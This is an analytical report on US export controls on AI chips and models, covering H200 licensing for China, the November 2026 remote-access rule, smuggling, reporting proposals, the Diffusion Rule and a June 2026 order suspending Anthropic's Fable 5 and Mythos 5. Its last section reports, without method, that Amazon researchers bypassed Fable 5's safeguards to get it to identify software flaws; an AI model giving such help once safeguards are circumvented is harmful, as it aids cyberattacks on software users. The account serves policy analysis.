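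Some of the evidence supports this. Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, and CSIS reached a similar conclusion about the chip controls. US officials seem to agree, since Tom's Hardware reports that they approved the H200 partly to slow China's move to its own chips.

The argument about research money looks much weaker for Nvidia. Customers headquartered in the United States brought it $149.6 billion in the year to January 2026, more than its worldwide revenue the year before. The argument may hold better for toolmakers and smaller suppliers. ITIF nevertheless supports controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines, arguing that it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish."

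The claim that the controls strengthened Chinese competitors is harder to settle. Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022, and ITIF itself lists large state funds from 2014 and 2019. When Washington reopened the market, Beijing held the chips at the border. It evidently wanted to protect Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers whether or not Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. The controls probably gave those companies more customers and made their success more urgent, but lifting the controls would not have restored Nvidia's old market.

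Nvidia lobbied for years, and the H200 decision shows that lobbying could loosen the rules. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia also asked to sell advanced Blackwell chips and never got permission, despite Huang's strong personal relationship with President Trump. Rivalry with China was therefore enough to make two successive US administrations override one of the world's most valuable companies, at least on whether it could sell its best products to willing customers abroad.

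## What Chinese buyers lost and what they could still get

Nvidia could sell most of the chips it couldn't send to China to other buyers, but its Chinese customers had no comparable alternative. AMD needed the same licences, foreign foundries couldn't make substitutes for them, and China's own chipmakers lacked the machines to produce substitutes in quantity. BIS has little direct power over Chinese companies, but it could make compute scarcer in China by blocking sales from their suppliers.

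### From a refused licence to scarce compute

A buyer whose supplier can't get a licence often settles for a weaker chip. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that the H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as the H20, depending on the number format, so a developer would need 3,300 to 6,690 H20s to match 1,000 H100s. The gap is widest in training. It is smaller when running a finished model, because that depends more on memory and the H20 kept its high-bandwidth memory.

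Buyers also tend to pay more for the chips they can still get. Companies competing for a limited supply bid up the price of chips already in the country and the rent for time on them. Anyone who supplies restricted chips illegally will want extra money for the risk.

Even a buyer whose supplier eventually gets a licence loses time. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* reported in May 2026 that approvals were taking months. BIS had lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, insisted on reviewing almost every application himself. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every year, so a buyer who waits several months misses much of the period when a chip is close to the best available.

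Chinese companies could at least go on using the A100s, H800s and H20s that they had bought before BIS restricted each of them.

No public source gives a full breakdown of China's compute. The clearest estimate is for the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites Institute for Progress figures, via Nikkei Asia, which suggest that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The rest is in China and comes from legally imported, Chinese-made and smuggled chips, for which estimates are much rougher.

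### Licensed imports and the H200

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The announcement also covered AMD's MI325X, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Trump argued that H200 sales would cut demand for Chinese chips and so help American companies stay ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, warned that the H200 sales would speed up China's bid for technological and military dominance.

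The rule that put this into effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), limited case-by-case review to chips below a ceiling on both processing performance and memory speed. The vendors' published specifications give these approximate figures:

| | Ceiling | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
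| Total processing performance | below 21,000 | 15,800 | 20,900 | 36,000 |
| Memory speed (GB per second) | below 6,500 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 |

The ceiling is just high enough for the MI325X but far too low for the B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It is more than four times 4,800, the score at which the 2023 rule puts a chip among the most tightly controlled. Chinese buyers could now hope to get chips far stronger than the H20, but not the ones American developers were buying at the time.

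Several conditions put American customers ahead of Chinese ones. The vendor must certify that filling the Chinese order won't delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, or take up foundry capacity needed for chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users. Under the 50% cap on volume, if Nvidia had supplied a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

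Other conditions concern security. The customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the vendor must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. The independent laboratory that checks the chips may test a sample from each batch.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. A Beijing company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s in China than at its own data centre in Malaysia. BIS expected the change to bring in only about 100 more applications a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

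In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on these applications. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 vendors applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved about 879,000, or 26%. The larger approvals below combine Outlook India's and Mathur's figures for Nvidia and AMD.

| Buyer | Chips approved (approximate) |
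|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 150,000 |
| DiDi | 100,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious national security review.

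Nvidia had planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Newsmax. Outlook India reports that about ten companies had clearance by May, but none had received any chips. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

The two sets of figures are compatible, because a licence permits a sale but does not require one. The vendor still has to get the chips tested and meet the conditions on American supply, and the customer still has to want them when Beijing was discouraging purchases. Shipments increased later. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would be about 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. That is hard to reconcile with the reported stock of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip can count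 as exported to China before it reaches a data centre on the mainland.

The US government was no longer the main obstacle to sales of the chips it had approved. It still prevented sales of the other 2.5 million that vendors had asked to ship, and of anything above the ceiling.

### Chinese chips

In a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued that Chinese production was tiny. According to Tom's Hardware, he expected SMIC to make 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors, about 70 times as many. These figures are a poor guide to the present because he assumed that SMIC's output would not grow in 2025 and left out other Chinese designs. He was also arguing for tighter controls.

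A broader measure also suggests that Chinese chips supplied little of the world's compute. *Beyond Chips*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, reproduces figures from Stanford's AI Index that attribute 96% of global AI compute in the last quarter of 2025 to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, leaving at most 4% for Huawei, AMD and all other suppliers. The paper describes the 96% as the share that US firms control, but the figures classify compute by who supplied the chip, so Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre count towards it.

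US officials disagreed about how fast Huawei was catching up. The administration had reportedly cited Huawei's progress as one reason to allow H200 sales. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes a second letter from Moolenaar, written days after the announcement, that disputed this reasoning. Moolenaar argued that the progress came from a chip whose parts Huawei had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers, and that Huawei's next chip would probably be worse because the company would have to rely on Chinese factories alone.

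Software is a difficulty as well as manufacturing. Engineers have written much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving a training run to another company's chips can mean rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Singh reports that large Chinese technology companies still relied heavily on CUDA in November 2026. DeepSeek was an exception and planned to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027.

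### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. For example, a data centre in Malaysia can buy the chips, and engineers in Beijing can send it their programs and data over the internet. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

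For years it was unclear whether this was legal. The 2023 rule covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether that included chips for a data centre that only rented them to such a company. In a 2025 policy statement, described in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned suppliers that training AI models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited weapons or military-intelligence use, but it did not require a licence for all such work. BIS now maintains that supplying chips for rental to Chinese companies has required a licence since 2023.

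Some Chinese companies had bought chips outright for their foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that these purchases needed licences too, according to Quartz (2026). But FDD (2026) pointed out that companies that had bought chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS explicit power over remote use. The bill would extend export control law to restricted technology that foreigners use through the cloud. The Senate had not passed it when BIS acted under its existing powers in November 2026.

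### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent significant amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Its stated purpose is to stop those companies from using American chips to train advanced models. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

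National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, summed over all the chips that the restricted customers can access. About 760 H200s, at about 15,800 units each, would reach it, as would about 330 B200s. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which would total about 32 million units. The threshold therefore leaves room for small projects but covers a training run like V3's.

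Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading work over several sites. An operator that bought its chips legally still needs a licence for the new use if it later starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that a supplier must find out how the data centre screens its customers. If the data centre won't explain, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping, or the law presumes that it knew of the restricted use.

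Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The same firm points out that BIS did not define the "significant volume" of compute that makes an existing data centre subject to this deadline, or say clearly whether an operator must add up the compute it rents to separate Chinese companies. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

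It also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. A vendor that could previously supply a bank in Singapore without a licence now needs one. The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore still equip its Singapore data centre without these licences, but the separate limit on renting to Chinese companies applies to it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also notes a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

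The rule's text makes it effective on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and schedules publication for 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule was published that day. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) instead says that it took effect immediately on 16 November, the day the text became public.

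If BIS enforces the rule strictly, remote access is unlikely to provide as much as a third of China's compute in 2027. Chinese developers could still rent below the threshold, use data centres that have licences, or rent chips that don't contain controlled American technology. The rule also doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because it applies only to exports and transfers abroad.

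### Illegal diversion

Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely because smugglers' sales figures aren't public. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Even the median would add substantially to China's supply of powerful chips.

The US Justice Department is criminally investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere.

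Counting both chips that reached China illegally and chips rented abroad risks counting the same chips twice or attributing legal rentals to smuggling. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which BIS does not allow to be exported to China. If DePue is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad or obtained them through diversion, and their use of the chips alone doesn't show which.

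### Shortage and the gap with American models

Chinese developers have said publicly that they are short of compute. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to training with less compute than the leading proprietary models used. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

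A developer has some reason to blame hardware for a weaker model, but Chinese companies also behaved as if they were short of compute. They rented a lot of it abroad despite the legal uncertainty, and American vendors are unlikely to have sought licences for 3.4 million chips without expecting buyers.

The measured gap in models is smaller than the apparent gap in chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That estimate predates Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, which observers saw as a major step towards closing the gap.

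A gap in months is a weak measure of how much the controls hurt Chinese developers. Followers can learn from published research and from the leader's products, so they may need less compute to reach a given level than the first company did. The gap also covers only a few of the best models. A country might have enough chips to train those but too few to run them for hundreds of millions of users, which is the problem Lin described.

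### Slower progress or faster adaptation

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity led Chinese developers to work more efficiently. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, and attributes this to better memory management and synthetic data. The paper concludes that such companies are working around hardware limits rather than being held back by them.

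DeepSeek's H800s had the same processing power as Nvidia's H100 and, apart from slower links between chips, were close to the best hardware of 2023. Its success shows that good engineers could make up for slow links, but it is much weaker evidence that they could make up for having a fifth as many chips. And if Moonshot and the others did use Blackwell chips, their latest models are hardly evidence that Chinese developers can manage without American hardware.

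In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) tried to measure adaptation more systematically by counting "forks" of language-model software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Forks are copies that developers make to use or change a project. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 14.3 per 100 projects associated with China and by 1.2 per 100 projects associated with the United States. The increase was largest around export controls that directly restricted compute. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them more cheaply.

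This is decent evidence that Chinese developers turned to open and efficient AI at about the time the controls tightened, but weaker evidence that the controls caused the change. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, which gave Chinese technology companies a reason to work on language models regardless of the controls. The comparison with American projects accounts for worldwide trends but not for trends specific to China, where the government was already promoting open software. Releasing a model's weights is also a sensible way for any company that is behind to win users. Forks measure interest in a project, so they can't be used to estimate how good Chinese models would have been with more chips.

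The American Action Forum argues that controls can delay a rival but not stop it, and cites the Cold War restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc as a precedent. This fits the evidence better than either extreme. A shortage can push a developer to become more efficient and still leave it behind where it would otherwise have been. When DeepSeek publishes a way to halve the cost of training, American companies can also use it, on their much larger stock of chips.

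To separate the two effects, researchers need to know how much compute went into comparable Chinese and American models. The case for adaptation would be strong if Chinese developers consistently reached the same performance with less compute, using methods their competitors had not yet found. But developers rarely publish complete figures. They sometimes report the compute used for the final training run, which leaves out the earlier experiments.

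A sudden change in access would be more informative, and the February 2027 deadline could bring one. It could affect Chinese companies that rely heavily on chips rented abroad much more than those that mostly use their own. If the companies that lose rented capacity fall behind the others and release fewer or smaller models, a lack of compute was holding them back, but if they keep pace, they had found ways to manage with less. The comparison will only work if BIS withholds licences and the companies can't replace the lost capacity through smuggling.

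If DeepSeek trains V5 mainly on Huawei hardware and the model matches the best American models of its time, that would show that Chinese chips could replace Nvidia's for at least one leading developer. It would not by itself show that the export controls caused the switch, though they gave DeepSeek a strong motive to try.

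## What the controls asked of US AI developers

An American developer could train a model in the United States and release it there without asking BIS for permission. The controls mainly affected developers when they sent chips or models abroad or dealt with restricted customers. Three other measures would have applied more directly to developers or their cloud suppliers, but none of them came fully into force.

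### From buying chips to serving customers

In 2024, a San Francisco company planning to train a leading model at a data centre in Texas would have needed no licence to buy the chips or rent time on them, and BIS didn't limit how many it could have.

BIS also did not limit the size of training runs. A few thousand H100s in one room would meet the 2022 rule's definition of a supercomputer, but that rule applied to supercomputers in China, so a US developer could build one ten times as large in Texas without telling BIS.

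The controls required no safety test before, during or after training. Leading developers did test for dangerous capabilities, but under their own policies and voluntary agreements with the government. Some US states have since passed safety laws for developers.

After training a model, a US developer could release it in any form it liked, including by putting the weights online for anyone to download, because the EAR generally don't cover published technology. Meta did this in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained on up to 16,000 H100s. A Beijing lab could download the model even though BIS would have refused to let it buy those chips.

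Most leading American developers instead keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. This ordinarily didn't need a licence either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, because it sent the user no goods, software or technology. The same reasoning suggests that a developer running its model in Texas for a foreign customer was not exporting the model. OpenAI began blocking access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese groups in September 2025, but both acted under their own terms of service.

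### Foreign staff, data centres abroad and restricted customers

AI companies employ many foreign researchers, including Chinese nationals. The deemed-export rule could have made employing them difficult, but BIS did not apply the rule to the chip control. The control therefore did not require a licence for a Chinese engineer to work on the Texas cluster, though other controls on chipmaking technology might apply if the company also designed its own chips.

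A developer that wanted to train or run its models abroad faced more requirements, because the chips could need an export licence. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced chips needed a licence for about 40 countries before November 2026. Chips for a data centre in the United Arab Emirates needed one, but chips for a data centre in Britain did not. Microsoft, which trains its own models and has supplied much of OpenAI's compute, disclosed in November 2025 that it had shipped the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. So some American developers, or their suppliers, needed licences to equip data centres in certain countries.

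The Entity List could also bind a developer. The San Francisco company would need a licence to give SenseTime a copy of its private weights, just as a vendor would need one to ship SenseTime ordinary processors.

The November 2026 rule on remote access affects the business of serving models more directly. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that it also covers remote access used to train or supply models for companies from China and other restricted countries. An American developer that served a large Chinese customer from rented chips in Malaysia could therefore trigger the licence requirement if the computing power exceeded the threshold.

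### Reporting foreign cloud customers

In October 2023 President Biden ordered several agencies to deal with the risks of advanced AI (Executive Order 14110). As a result, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 aimed at foreigners who rent American computers. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report within 15 days any transaction in which a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

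The department put off setting the technical threshold. The executive order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion) on a very large cluster. A run of that size would take a little over three months on about 30,000 H100s, each running at 40% of its advertised speed.

The proposal would have required cloud companies to report on their foreign customers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have had to comply because they rent out compute, but a developer that only rented compute for its own use would not have. If an American and a Singaporean company trained identical models in the same Texas data centre, the cloud company would have had to report only the Singaporean one. The Biden administration left office without finalising the proposal.

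### Reporting large training runs

The executive order also told the Commerce Department to collect information from American developers. BIS did this first through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential "dual-use foundation models", meaning very large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. In September it proposed to make the reporting regular. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2024), covered anyone in the United States, and American companies and citizens abroad, who did either of the following or planned to within six months:

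- train a model using more than 10^26 operations
- acquire or build a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second

The second threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many at 8 bits. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold a thousand times lower.

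A company over either threshold would have had to notify BIS every quarter and answer the agency's questions within 30 days. A notification due on 15 April, for example, would have listed all the covered work the company planned up to 15 October. BIS would have asked how the company protected its training runs, who held the model's weights and how the weights were secured. It would also have asked for the results of any red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. A company that had stopped all covered work would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters.

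BIS expected the proposed rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, which is very little for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. The proposal was also mild. BIS wanted to see the results of any safety tests, but the rule would not have required companies to run tests or stopped them from releasing a model that did badly.

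The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries important to national defence. BIS argued that the American defence industry would need these models to remain internationally competitive, and that the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough to use. It also wanted warning of capabilities that foreign adversaries or terrorists might exploit. The only duty this placed on American developers was to report, and foreign competition was one of the reasons for it.

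AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, shows that BIS had not finalised the proposal by mid-November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on his first day in office in January 2025. So of these measures, only the earlier survey required developers to give the government information about their models.

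### The Diffusion Rule

A week before Trump took office, BIS issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It limited chip exports to most of the world and imposed what Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes as the first export controls on model weights.

The weights control applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had used at least 10^26 operations. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the aim was to keep advanced models from people who might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. The requirements depended on what a developer did with the weights:

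| What a US developer did with weights above the threshold | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Kept them in the United States | No export licence |
| Published them for anyone to download | No export licence |
| Copied them to its own data centre in London or São Paulo | No licence if the site met BIS security standards |
| Copied them to a Brazilian company's servers in São Paulo | Licence |
| Copied them to a data centre in China | Licence |

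Published models were exempt even if they were just as capable as closed ones, so a developer could have avoided the control by publishing its model, which would also have made it available to the people BIS was worried about. The exemption made some sense, because an export control can do little about files that are already public. BIS also exempted closed models that were no better than the best open ones. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS would have judged this by the compute needed to match the best open model. If that took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

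Meeting the security standards would have been a developer's main practical duty, because they applied even to its own data centres in allied countries. FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists 15 January 2026 as the compliance date for the standards, eight months later than for the rest of the rule. Foreign staff would again have caused little difficulty. Perkins Coie notes that American and allied companies did not need a deemed-export licence to share model weights with their permanent regular employees.

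The rule also placed some duties on cloud companies that helped others train models. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces a warning about customers with headquarters or parent companies outside the United States and its close allies. If such a customer was training a model above the threshold, even inside the United States, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. Another provision extended the control to weights produced abroad on chips subject to US rules, including fine-tuned versions of existing models.

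The limits on chips might have affected developers more than the control on weights. BIS divided the world into close allies, embargoed countries such as China, and everyone else, with a cap on the total computing power that each country in the last group could import. Large American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build data centres outside the caps, but only if they kept most of their chips at home or in allied countries. A company with a million controlled chips would have needed:

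- at least 500,000 in the United States
- at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries together
- no more than 70,000 in any other single country

Under the controls, a US developer could not have moved most of its training to a country such as the United Arab Emirates, however cheap the electricity there. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised companies to assess the controls' effect on their plans for training as well as deployment. But a developer that stayed in the United States could have trained a model of any size and released it to the public without any safety testing.

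Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that chipmakers, the European Commission and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had objected to the rule. Smith complained that it signaled to 120 countries that they could not count on American AI.

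The rule formally remained in place for another 18 months, until BIS rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026 as part of the remote-access rule. Morrison Foerster notes that the rescission removed the weights control entirely but kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The replacement was stricter in one respect, because it limited access for Chinese companies to 12 million units of processing performance, while the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import 26.9 million units (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. No general export control then applied to developers' weights, although Anthropic had received an individual export order in June 2026 over its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

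### Whether developers gained chips

The controls could have helped American developers by leaving more chips for them. This was the main issue in the debate over the GAIN AI Act, which Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025. It would have required vendors to offer advanced chips to American customers before exporting them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October, but Congress left it out of the final law in December.

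The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that officials at Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they supported it too. Anthropic also backed it. Nvidia argued that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, and had insisted in September that H20 sales didn't reduce the supply of its other chips.

Nvidia's claim is hard to accept for the whole period. An H20 uses the same die as an H100, so it takes up as much foundry capacity. While Nvidia could sell every H100 it made, each H20 it sent to China potentially meant one fewer H100 for another buyer. The 2023 controls may therefore have freed few chips for American developers, since Chinese buyers kept taking a large share of Nvidia's output as weaker chips. The controls probably freed more after April 2025, when the H20 needed a licence too.

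By a rough calculation, Nvidia's customers outside China bought about 12% more in the year to January 2026 than they would have if China's share of its revenue had stayed the same. That share fell from 19% the year before to 9%. At 19% of the same total sales, China would have bought about $21 billion more, and customers elsewhere $21 billion less. The 12% figure probably overstates the effect of the US controls, because Chinese regulators also discouraged purchases. The calculation also treats all Nvidia products as interchangeable, though making fewer gaming chips doesn't necessarily produce more H100s.

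Having 12% more chips might have added less than 12% more compute if companies lacked the electricity to run them all. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that his biggest problem was electricity and that he might have chips in stock he couldn't plug in. But OpenAI had delayed part of its GPT-4.5 release in February 2025 because it had run out of GPUs. Extra chips would have helped a company in OpenAI's position much more than one in Microsoft's.

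Nobody outside Nvidia can tell from public data whether its sales to China hurt American customers. That would take records of which orders Nvidia delayed, and which it filled with capacity it would otherwise have used for China. Nvidia doesn't publish these records, and it has an obvious interest in denying any harm.

### Whether developers gained from weaker rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, so any benefit to them from weaker Chinese rivals has to come from customers elsewhere. A Chinese company with too few chips may be slower to release a model, or unable to serve many foreign users. But if the shortage also encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, it may have made competition harder for American developers. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a published model, and American cloud companies can sell access to it cheaply using their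 much larger stock of chips. The controls could therefore have slowed Chinese developers while also lowering the prices American developers could charge.

American developers disagreed about the controls. In its March 2025 submission to the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic called for tighter limits, including on the H20. The next month it endorsed the Diffusion Rule but wanted a lower limit on what buyers in the middle group of countries could import without a licence. OpenAI proposed in its submission to keep the rule's three groups of countries but admit more countries to the top one. Google complained in its submission that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies, and Microsoft had already urged the administration to drop the caps on friendly countries.

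The caps would have constrained Google's and Microsoft's worldwide cloud businesses, while Anthropic mostly rented its compute from others. Microsoft's position fits its commercial interest especially well, since it wanted fewer limits on its own foreign data centres but supported giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones. Anthropic's position would also help it commercially, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has consistently argued for chip controls on security grounds, and a company can believe in a policy that benefits it. These submissions are good evidence of what developers expected from the rules, but they can't show how much anyone gained.

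## The June 2026 export order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The order lasted 18 days.

### From release to shutdown

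Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to a small group of partners, who could use it for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who claimed that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

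Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, the same tool BIS had used to stop Nvidia's H20 sales. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, in which Lutnick required a licence to export or transfer the models to any country or to any "foreign person" wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply.

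Under the EAR, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. An online service can usually tell which country a user is connecting from, but that is a poor guide to citizenship. For example, a German engineer on a work visa in Chicago is a foreign person. Anthropic also sells to businesses, so it would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* called the result "tantamount to a blanket ban".

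A chip vendor would have found such an order much easier to follow, because it ships to a named buyer and usually has weeks to check who that buyer is. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where such physical chokepoints exist. Anthropic, by contrast, claimed to have deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. BIS had left deemed exports out of its chip controls, but Lutnick's letter expressly included them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a commentary for the legal publication Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

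Anthropic's other models stayed available, which must have limited the disruption for many customers. The company has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts.

### Whether the weakness justified the order

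Lutnick said he was concerned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, but he did not explain in the letter why this was likely. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious weakness, officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. He presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

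Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Responding to a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

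In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only minor, previously known flaws. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so withdrawing models over a failing of this size would halt new releases across the industry. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules and a technical basis.

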